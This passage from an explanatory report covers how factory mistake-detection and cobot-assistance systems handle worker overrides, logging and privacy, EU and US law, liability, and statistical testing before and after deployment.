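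| No override | For a reliable sensor on a hidden, critical step | Best for the protective stop |

*Dismissing once* should cancel only one message about one part. If the worker puts the part down and picks up another, the system should check again. A gesture or a foot pedal may be better than a button on the screen, since the worker often has both hands full. Carrying on with the work can also count as a dismissal when the cue is only a light.

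*Silencing for a time* is useful when a new batch of washers sets off the same alarm on every unit. The worker should be able to silence that alarm alone, and a small lamp should stay lit while it is silenced. The silence should end with the shift at the latest, so that the next worker doesn't unknowingly start without that check. Hospitals have had this problem when staff switched off alarms and forgot about them.

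*Continuing with a reason* makes the worker pause, and the reason helps to tune the software. A short list of reasons is enough, such as "part is right", "approved substitute" and "rework". If there is an empty text box instead, workers will mostly just type a full stop. But any extra effort makes obeying easier than refusing, so the worker should be able to give the reason after finishing the step.

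*Asking a supervisor* provides a second pair of eyes but makes the worker wait. If each wait takes two minutes, the ten false alarms a shift allowed by a modest budget would take 20 minutes. The roughly 350 that the tangram software would raise would take nearly 12 hours, which is longer than an eight-hour shift. A supervisor who is behind schedule may also approve everything, so they should bring a gauge or a drawing to check the work against.

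*No override* is right for a protective stop, because the worker may not see the arm coming and can't undo a crushed finger. But anyone should be able to stop the machine at any time without giving a reason. Similarly, EU safety law bars employers from penalising a worker for leaving a workstation when in serious and imminent danger.

A locked quality check with no override needs a backup procedure, because sensors break. If the screw counter fails, for example, a technician can switch the bench to a manual check with a torque wrench. Without such a procedure, someone will improvise a way around the check, such as taping over a sensor.

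### When the worker turns out to be right

When a worker's override proves right, the lock should open, the message should clear and the unit should pass without a mark against the worker. The system should also stop raising the same alarm about the same part, which the software on the 737 MAX in effect failed to do.

When a worker dismisses an alarm, the system usually can't tell at once whether the alarm was correct. The dismissal is evidence that it was false, but not proof, and software that learned from every dismissal would gradually learn to ignore workers' real mistakes. Somebody has to check a sample of the overridden units by another method, such as a gauge. If three out of 50 have the wrong cover, the share of mistaken overrides is probably between 1% and 17%, a range narrow enough to tell a fairly good detector from a useless one.

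A plant can, for example, set a rule that if different workers override the same message five times in a shift and a check supports them, the system stops giving that message until an engineer has reviewed it. The plant should tell workers what happened to their objections, because people who press "part is right" every day with no result will soon press whatever is quickest.

When a worker wrongly overrides an alarm, the plant should respond calmly, correct the unit, and find out why the worker didn't believe the alarm. If it punishes honest mistakes, workers will obey false alarms to protect themselves.

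### Autonomy, stress and job quality

There is little direct evidence on these systems, and most of it is about software that sets the pace or measures output. An editorial by Billing and colleagues summarises an experiment in which the human led the work with a cobot, the cobot led it slowly, or the cobot led it fast. People reported a lower workload when they had more autonomy. The editorial gives no effect sizes, and leading the work is a much bigger freedom than being able to dismiss a red light.

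A Eurofound study, cited in Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), linked algorithmic performance monitoring to greater strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This association may partly reflect a tendency for employers to monitor jobs that were already stressful. In an October 2026 survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU, 42% used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses.

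Other results are more favourable. OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports surveys of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, in which workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions. Training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in which an algorithm assigned work, and presents it as a case where both managers and workers can gain. That result may not carry over to assembly correction, because being assigned a task by software is less intimate than having it correct your hand movements.

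Consultation has some experimental support too. For *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD working paper, researchers took a simulated management system into three German manufacturing firms and changed its settings to shift the balance between productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design. Aloisi and De Stefano summarise the study as showing that consultation "preserved productivity gains", but the paper reports only that participants judged the design would preserve them. Nobody measured this on a production line.

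There is reasonable evidence that autonomy makes controlled work less taxing, but almost none for any particular kind of override. A plant could learn more by varying the override at a few benches and asking the workers there about their workload.

### The log as a record of the worker

A system that warns about mistakes produces a log of what it flagged, when, at which step and how the worker responded. Engineers need this log to find bad thresholds and confusing parts. If the log also names the worker, it is a list of that person's apparent mistakes, and a manager may be tempted to use it to rank people.

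Ranking workers by their number of alarms would work poorly. Suppose two workers each do 2,000 steps a shift, and the software catches 77% of mistakes and gives a false alarm on 1% of correct steps. If one worker makes four mistakes and the other two, the first will get about 23 alarms and the second about 22, despite making half as many mistakes. If dark gloves interfere with the camera and raise the more careful worker's false alarm rate to 1.5%, that worker will get about 31 alarms and look worse than the other. Counting overrides is no better, since a worker who gets more false alarms has more to override.

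Workers who suspect that a system is judging them change what they do. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied a large logistics company in Germany that used sensors and AI to analyse manual work, identifying movements such as walking, bending and lifting. The study drew on 16 interviews, mostly with managers, engineers and data scientists, and a two-day site visit that included informal conversations with workers. Some workers called themselves "lab rats", and process engineers said that workers who distrusted the measurement had left off the wearable sensors, removed fixed ones or deliberately worked more slowly.

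The company had agreed with its works councils to make participation voluntary, use the data only anonymously and record nothing during breaks. The agreement also ruled out real-time monitoring, which the software could do. The agreement helped, but workers accepted the measurements mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders. Many didn't understand the explanations. Knowledge about the work still moved from the shop floor to the engineers. The study covers one company and can't show how often workers elsewhere would resist.

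At an assembly bench, the effects would probably include workers obeying false alarms to keep their records clean and hiding mistakes from the camera instead of correcting them openly. Both would make the log useless for tuning the system, because it would show fewer overrides and alarms even though the product was no better.

#### The Amazon case

In a French case, a regulator and a court disagreed about such records. Scanners in Amazon's warehouses recorded each worker's activity. One indicator, called "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error if someone storing items scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan and interruptions in scanning, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Amazon kept the data for 31 days and used it in weekly assessments, among other things.

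In December 2023, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined the company €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the regulator considered this indicator and two that tracked pauses illegal, and keeping the data for 31 days excessive. Supervisors could use real-time data and, for example, weekly totals to help a struggling worker, without every detail from the past month.

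France's highest administrative court partly disagreed. PPC Land, a trade-news site, reports in *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* that in December 2025 the court found all three indicators lawful. It accepted that the scanning indicator served to find storage errors and didn't force anyone to work at a certain speed. But it upheld the finding on the 31 days, because Amazon hadn't shown why it needed each indicator for that long.

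By this reasoning, a cue that flags a likely mistake as it happens would probably be acceptable. Storing a month of alarms under each worker's name would need a specific justification, and the possibility that the data might be useful later is not enough.

#### Keeping the two uses apart

Leaving names out of the tuning log is the simplest protection, but it may not be enough where one person works at each bench, because the time of an alarm and the shift roster together identify that person. Totals by step and week, combined across shifts, are safer. Engineers can keep short video clips of disputed alarms that show only hands and parts, and delete them once someone has decided whether the alarm was correct.

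To reduce help as workers gain skill, the system needs a record of each person. A worker could carry that record on a badge or open it with a code, and decide whether to show it to a trainer. The plant should state in writing whether it may use the logs after a serious accident, since it probably couldn't keep a promise of complete secrecy during an investigation.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Software that only checks which cover is on the tube probably doesn't fit that description. If a plant uses the alarms to assess workers, the system may become high-risk, and the plant may take on the legal duties of the provider, the company that developed or sold the system.

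High-risk systems must allow oversight by a person who can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Employers must choose someone with the competence and authority to do this, but it need not be the worker at the bench, so a plant could meet the requirement by giving an override only to a supervisor. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this does not give workers a right to refuse it. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, so the French ruling will still matter.

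None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them.

| What | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products or their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

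National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers employment, and the law firm VdA gives both later dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation, so a supplier of a camera that stops a robot should check which rules now apply.

Until then, workers' main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law behind the Amazon case. It limits what a plant may record, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with it and still put unreasonable pressure on people. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further by giving people who find work through apps, but not factory employees, access to human review of significant decisions and a right to contest them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national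 law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, which its executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped to see adopted in early December. Even then, Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the proposal.

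German workers have a stronger position if they have elected a works council. The employer needs the council's approval to introduce technology that can monitor performance, as Krzywdzinski and colleagues explain, and a camera over a bench can do that. The council can also examine the mental and physical stress that a system causes. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The works agreement is therefore the natural place to settle who may override what, who may read the log and when the plant deletes it.

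American workers have much less to rely on. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Automated and algorithmic management is already here* describes weakened labour protections and companies that often use algorithmic management in ways that reduce autonomy. Workers appear to have no general federal right to override a system or see its log. Unionised employers usually have to bargain over changes to working conditions, which can include monitoring. Some states have gone further for warehouses. California, for example, requires large warehouses to disclose their quotas and bars quotas that keep people from taking breaks, but these rules don't cover ordinary assembly plants.

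### Who answers for an injury or a defect

The rules differ between countries and depend on the facts, so the following is only the usual pattern.

| | After an override | After obedience |
|---|---|---|
| The worker is injured | Insurance usually pays, and investigators ask why the plant allowed the override | Insurance usually pays, and the employer and the maker have more to explain |
| A defect reaches a customer | The company answers to the customer and may look into the worker's decision | The company answers to the customer and may claim against the supplier |

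In Germany and most of the United States, accident insurance pays for injuries at work whoever was at fault, and in return the worker generally can't sue the employer. A worker who overrides the system in good faith but turns out to be wrong therefore normally still gets compensation, although some US states reduce it if the worker wilfully broke a safety rule. Under EU law, the employer remains responsible for safety even when a worker fails in their own duties.

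Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, someone injured by a defective mistake detector can also claim against its maker without proving negligence, but still has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

A customer who receives a faulty cylinder will turn to the company, not to the worker who assembled it. German courts don't make employees pay for slight carelessness, and they divide the loss between employer and employee for ordinary negligence. In the United States, dismissal is the more realistic threat, since most employers can dismiss workers without giving a reason. In both countries, blame for an override is therefore likely to come up first in a disciplinary meeting.

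How a worker's response to an alarm is judged afterward depends on what the log contains. If it shows only that a red light came on and the worker pressed a button to dismiss it, the worker looks reckless. The log should also show the exact message, how long the worker had to decide and how often that alarm had been right in the past month. A worker who had half a second to decide and dismissed an alarm that was usually wrong made a reasonable choice, even if the alarm was right that time. If the worker instead obeyed a mistaken alarm and fitted the wrong cover, they did what the plant had set up the system to make them do.

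## Testing the system before and after it goes into use

A plant can tell from the log how often alarms have been right only if somebody has compared them with the finished work. Published results can't replace that comparison, because software that works well for assembling Duplo blocks may work badly for assembling a pneumatic cylinder. The plant therefore has to run its own trials and keep measuring once the system is in use.

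### The order of trials

The plant should begin with trials in which a wrong alarm can't affect anybody.

| Stage | What happens | What the plant should show before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded work | The software runs on recordings from the plant's own benches | It stays within the false-alarm budget and beats a timer, on workers and days that were not in its training data |
| Silent running | The software analyses live work, but nobody at the bench sees or hears its alarms | It is about as accurate as on the recordings, and its alarms come early enough to act on |
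| Volunteers | A few workers receive cues | They make fewer mistakes than without cues, rarely abandon a correct action and have no near misses because of a cue |
| Wider use | All shifts and product variants receive cues | Workers still respond to correct alarms after three months |
| Physical interventions | Tools lock, or a robot acts on a mistake | False stops are rare, the override works and there is a safe way out of every stop |

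Protective stops are outside this order, because they have to work from the first day that a robot moves near people.

Hospitals often run AI silently before doctors see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, the model scored a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't 90% of the time. When run silently, it did so only 50% of the time, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

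The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the figure to 85%. The researchers had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original collection and more often had the problem on the right side, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. After retraining, the figure was 91% on a second silent trial, although the model still flagged 46% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. Replacing a camera or changing the video compression in a plant could cause the same kind of failure.

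A plant should also test the system under difficult conditions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires such tests before an AI system leaves the silent stage, for example with scans that metal implants have distorted. The equivalents at an assembly bench are dark gloves, evening light and a hand covering the part.

During silent running, someone has to look for mistakes that the software missed, because reviewers who check only the alarms can calculate precision but not recall. Checking a sample of the steps without an alarm is inefficient. With the tangram software and one mistake in a hundred placements, only about 0.3% of those steps would contain a mistake, so a sample of 500 would include one or two. A gauge or final inspection that checks every unit is much better.

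The volunteer trial should compare work with and without cues, because the system's accuracy alone doesn't show how many mistakes the cues prevent. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) makes this point about hospital alerts. Volunteers are probably keener on the system than their colleagues are, so their opinions may be too favourable.

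Physical interventions need a separate silent stage, in which the system only records when it would have locked the tool or moved the arm. When the robot does begin to act, the plant should measure the worker's effort as well as the result. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), a study of people assembling parts with a cobot, measured the force and energy people exerted, how far they moved, how long they took and how often the assembly failed. A rise in force may mean that workers are resisting the robot.

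### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | Review each alarm and divide the false ones by the hours of actual work | Counting breaks as work, which makes the rate look lower |
| Mistakes caught in time | Find every mistake with an independent check, then look for an alarm early enough to prevent it | Counting alarms that came after the point of commitment |
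| Correct actions abandoned after a cue | Review video of false alarms for workers who put the right part back | Counting only the wrong parts that reach inspection |
| Time to resume | Time the gap between the end of the cue and the next action on the product | Ignoring skipped or repeated steps straight afterwards |
| Near misses | Collect workers' reports, and review video of dropped parts and slipping tools just after a cue | Blaming people who report them |
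| Overrides, and how many proved right | Count them all and check a sample with a gauge | Treating every override as a mistake, or every one as correct |
| Response in the first week and the third month | Time how long the same workers take to react to correct cues | Comparing different workers because some have left |

These records describe the system, and the plant shouldn't use them to rank workers.

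### How much data is enough

A system that makes no false stops in a trial may still make them in use. If false stops occur at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*T*. Thirty hours of silent running without a false stop are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.1 per hour, or nearly one per eight-hour shift. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per hour, a plant would need about 300 hours without a false stop.

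The same rule works for cases instead of hours. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends it to surgeons who have done more than 30 cases without seeing a particular complication. The rule ignores everything known beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that such knowledge is especially valuable when the count is zero. For example, if the software made false stops on the recordings, that evidence should still count after 30 hours without a false stop.

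The plant can apply the rule to how often workers obey false alarms. With the tangram software and a worker who misplaces one part in a hundred, the system does net harm if the worker replaces a right part with a wrong one after about 3% of false alarms. If nobody does this in 100 false alarms, the true share could still be as high as 3%. If nobody does it in 300, the limit falls to 1%.

When a test records some false alarms, the true average may be well above the observed rate. Ten in one shift are compatible with a true average of up to 17 per shift, so they don't show that the system meets a budget of ten per shift. Ten in two shifts give an upper limit of about 8.5 per shift, which is within that budget.

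Measuring recall takes longer, because each mistake provides only one observation. To measure a recall of about *R* to within a margin *d*, a plant needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *R*(1 − *R*) / *d*²

mistakes. For a recall near 0.77 and a margin of ten percentage points, *n* is 68. The table shows how much work that takes if a worker does 2,000 placements a shift.

| Mistakes per 100 placements | Placements needed | Shifts |
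|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,360 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 6,800 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 68,000 | 34 |

Halving the margin of error from ten percentage points to five requires a test with four times as many mistakes. The assembly test of Wen and colleagues' software included only 17 mistakes, so the margin of error for a recall of 0.77 would be about 20 points.

If cues halve the mistake rate from 1% to 0.5%, a plant needs about 4,700 placements with cues and 4,700 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate applies if mistakes are independent. If one tired worker makes most of them, the trial has to be longer and include more people.

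### Planting mistakes on purpose

Waiting for 68 mistakes can take weeks, so a plant may want to stage some. *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of recordings of industrial work, includes staged mistakes to get a variety without waiting for them to happen. Likely mistakes, such as skipping a safety step or using the wrong tool, were discussed with participants and experts. Participants also made some mistakes unintentionally, for example through fatigue. In the part of the collection for testing mistake detection, 62% of the recordings contain at least one mistake.

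Planted mistakes can help measure recall, but not precision, which depends on the base rate. The false-alarm rate has to come from ordinary work.

Tests with staged mistakes may also overestimate recall. A worker who knowingly fits the wrong cover may pause, hold it differently or move more slowly, whereas in a real slip the hand moves as it does in correct work. Test planners may also choose obvious mistakes, such as a missing part, over subtle ones, such as a seal that sits slightly too high.

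In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, Loginova and Keller (2026) had people watch 25 videos from each of four collections that include mistakes and rate how hard the mistakes were to notice, from 1 to 5 (hardest). The collection averages ranged from 1.63 to 2.32. The lowest was for a collection whose mistakes were mostly staged, although raters also found its mistakes the most natural-looking on video.

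This evidence is weak, because the raters knew where each mistake was, which makes any mistake seem more obvious. Loginova and Keller also suggest that collections with more mistakes per step tend to have easier ones, yet the cooking collection they describe as dense with mistakes was rated the most difficult. Raters thought that only 51% to 74% of the labelled mistakes would have affected the outcome, so a plant should agree on what counts as a mistake before it calculates recall in a trial.

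It is better to hide a planted mistake from the worker, for example by putting a rear cover in the front-cover bin, so that the worker reaches for it normally. This tests whether the camera recognises the cover, but not whether the system detects a hand going to the wrong bin. The factory should tell workers in advance that some parts will be wrong, mark those parts secretly and account for every one before the products leave. It should never plant a mistake that could injure someone. To test a robot's response to a hand, it can use a dummy.

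In an invented example, the software catches 62 of 68 planted mistakes (91%) but only 12 of 20 unplanned ones (60%). The plant should base its decision on the lower figure, even though a sample of 20 mistakes leaves a wide margin of error.

### Why a heeded warning looks like a false alarm

As in the predictive tangram sessions, a heeded warning and a false alarm look the same in a log, because the predicted mistake doesn't happen in either case.

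The table shows how large the problem is for the tangram software over 10,000 placements, with a base rate of 1% and workers who heed nine in ten correct warnings.

| | What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 under way | 31 completed |
| Correct alarms | 77 | 8 |
| False alarms | 2,216 | 2,285 |
| Precision | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Recall | 77% | 26% |

The software appears to perform worse the more often workers heed its warnings. Retraining it on this log would teach it to stop warning about the mistakes it is best at preventing.

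*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with medical risk scores. A high score for blood clots may lead a doctor to prescribe drugs for high blood pressure, which lowers the patient's risk. If researchers then update the score using data from these patients, high blood pressure looks less dangerous than it is.

In the tangram research, Mokhtar and colleagues allowed for this in training as well as testing. When they developed the network that predicts a piece's destination, they left out the 24 of their 72 pilot sessions in which people had received feedback before a mistake. They trained the network on 30 of the remaining 48 sessions and checked it on the rest.

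Analysing only the alarms that workers ignored doesn't solve the problem, because workers mostly ignore alarms that they can see are false. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, found a similar bias among patients whom doctors leave untreated, since these patients tend to have low risk scores. Data from untreated patients can still be used to detect a change in a model's accuracy, but only under certain conditions, such as when doctors' decisions depend only on recorded information or when the bias stays constant over time. Neither condition is likely to hold at an assembly bench, where workers can see the part and their trust in the system changes.

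Video review can identify some false alarms. If the worker was holding the front cover when a "rear cover" alarm sounded, the alarm was false whatever happened next. But if they were holding the rear cover, the reviewer can't tell whether they meant to fit it or move it aside.

### Periods and stations without warnings

The most reliable solution is to withhold some warnings. At one station, or during randomly chosen hours, the software records its alarms but doesn't warn the worker. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call the equivalent group of patients a *holdout set*. At an assembly bench, a check at the end of the step should still find the mistakes, so withholding warnings causes some rework but doesn't let faulty products through.

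If warnings are off for one hour in eight, a worker who does 2,000 placements a shift does 250 of them without warnings. At one mistake per hundred placements, collecting 68 mistakes would take about 27 shifts at one bench, or about a week at five benches. Large plants have an advantage in this kind of testing. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss from using a holdout set can grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the population size, so eight times as many people would mean only four times the loss.

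They also argue that withholding help can be more ethical, because it disadvantages only a small group, while an inaccurate score affects everyone. Workers should be able to see when the warnings are off, since otherwise they may assume that no warning means no mistake. Knowing the warnings are off may make them more careful than usual, so the mistake rate in these periods may be a little low.

A plant must not switch off protective stops to collect data. It also shouldn't withhold a warning about a mistake that nobody can find or undo later, such as missing glue in a brake. Instead, it can make deliberate mistakes on scrap units, use test objects and replay recordings from before the warnings began. These methods give less certain results, which is another reason to check such steps separately.

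### AURA and the timing of a robot's help

A robot that offers help has to choose both the right action and the right moment. Asad, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Framework for Responsive and Explainable Robotic Assistance with Intention Prediction*, present AURA, a system in which an AI model follows a task on video and rules determine when a robot should act, for example by fetching a bottle. To define good timing, they recorded a person operating the robot to help someone else and treated the operator's choices as correct.

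Their Appropriateness Score, or A-Score, runs from 0 to 1:

A = (Σ*L*ᵢ*q*ᵢ + *wTq*) / (Σ*L*ᵢ + *wT*)

*L*ᵢ is the length of each of the operator's actions, and *q*ᵢ is the quality of the system's matching action. *q*ᵢ is 1 for perfect timing, falls as the start and end times drift from the operator's, and is 0 if the system never chooses that action. *T* is the amount of time the robot should wait, and *q* falls as needless action takes up more of that time. *w* is the weight given to waiting.

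The researchers tested the score on an invented 100-second task in which the robot should help five times and wait for a total of 35 seconds.

| Robot's behaviour | A-Score |
|---|---|
| Copies the operator exactly | 1.00 |
| Also makes one needless 5-second movement | 0.97 |
| Does every other action perfectly and leaves out the rest | 0.70 |
| Never acts | 0.24 |
| Does everything 12 seconds late | 0.24 |
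| Does everything 15 seconds early | 0.14 |
| Acts at the right times but does the wrong things | 0.05 |

The score improves on a common F1 measure that matched actions by their start time and gave the robots in the last two rows a perfect mark. But a needless movement lowers the score by only 0.03, even though it could put an arm in somebody's way at a bench.

The score for a robot that never acts implies a *w* of about 0.6. With that weight, the idle robot would score about 0.92 if help were needed for only five seconds in a hundred. The A-Score therefore has the same weakness as accuracy when interventions are rare, and a plant should also report needless actions per hour.

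Asad and colleagues tested three models on recordings of tea-making. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.447, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.623 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.741. Flash-Lite acted two to three times as often as the operator. It took about four seconds to respond on average, compared with 11 and 15 seconds for the other two, so even the fastest model was too slow to stop a hand movement.

The industrial test used hand layup, in which a worker builds up a part from fibreglass sheets and resin. Flash-Lite scored 0.556 when it tracked the task on its own, and 0.801 when the researchers supplied the correct previous state, which would not be available in a factory. The researchers were the subjects, the standard depends on one operator's judgement, and the software only analysed recordings. AURA's scores therefore belong to the first stage of testing and don't show how workers would respond to the robot.

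### Signs that the system is failing

After the trials, plant staff need to know which changes are cause for concern. The table lists some common warning signs, with responses based on judgement.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms suddenly become more frequent | A moved camera, new lighting or a new batch of parts | Silence the affected message, find the cause and test again silently |
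| Alarms almost stop | A blocked camera or a software fault | Use other checks until the system detects a known wrong part again |
| More overrides prove right | Falling precision | Raise the threshold, or stop the message until an engineer has reviewed it |
| Workers react more slowly to correct alarms | Distrust or dulled perception | Remove false alarms first, then measure again |
| Inspection finds more mistakes that raised no alarm | Falling recall | Inspect every unit and repeat the recall test |
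| Workers put right parts back after false alarms | Too much trust in the system | Withdraw the cue, or change it to "check the part" |
| Workers cover the camera or bypass a lock | Needless interruptions | Ask them what gets in the way and fix it |
| A cue or stop causes a near miss | Bad timing or an unsafe stop | Switch off that intervention at once and investigate |

The second sign is easy to overlook because a system that has stopped working is as quiet as one that works perfectly. At the start of each shift, a worker can check for this failure by showing the camera a rear cover when the step calls for a front one.

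Gradual changes are harder to see than sudden ones because no single work shift looks unusual. Feng and colleagues use a *cumulative sum*, a running total that grows when results are repeatedly worse than expected. Their version detected a change during the COVID-19 pandemic in data from a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery.

A plant can use a much simpler version. Suppose it expects ten false alarms a shift. After each shift, it adds the number of false alarms to a running total and subtracts 12, setting the total to zero if the result is negative. Shifts with 11, 15, 17 and 18 false alarms give totals of 0, 3, 8 and 14. If the plant investigates when the total reaches 12, it will act after the fourth shift. These limits are examples, and the plant can choose its own by testing different limits on the counts from silent running.

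A software update, a new camera or a new product variant can invalidate earlier tests, so the plant should test the changed system with its cues withheld from workers before turning them back on. The person who monitors the system needs the authority to switch off a cue or a tool lock without waiting for a meeting, and needs a manual check ready to replace it.
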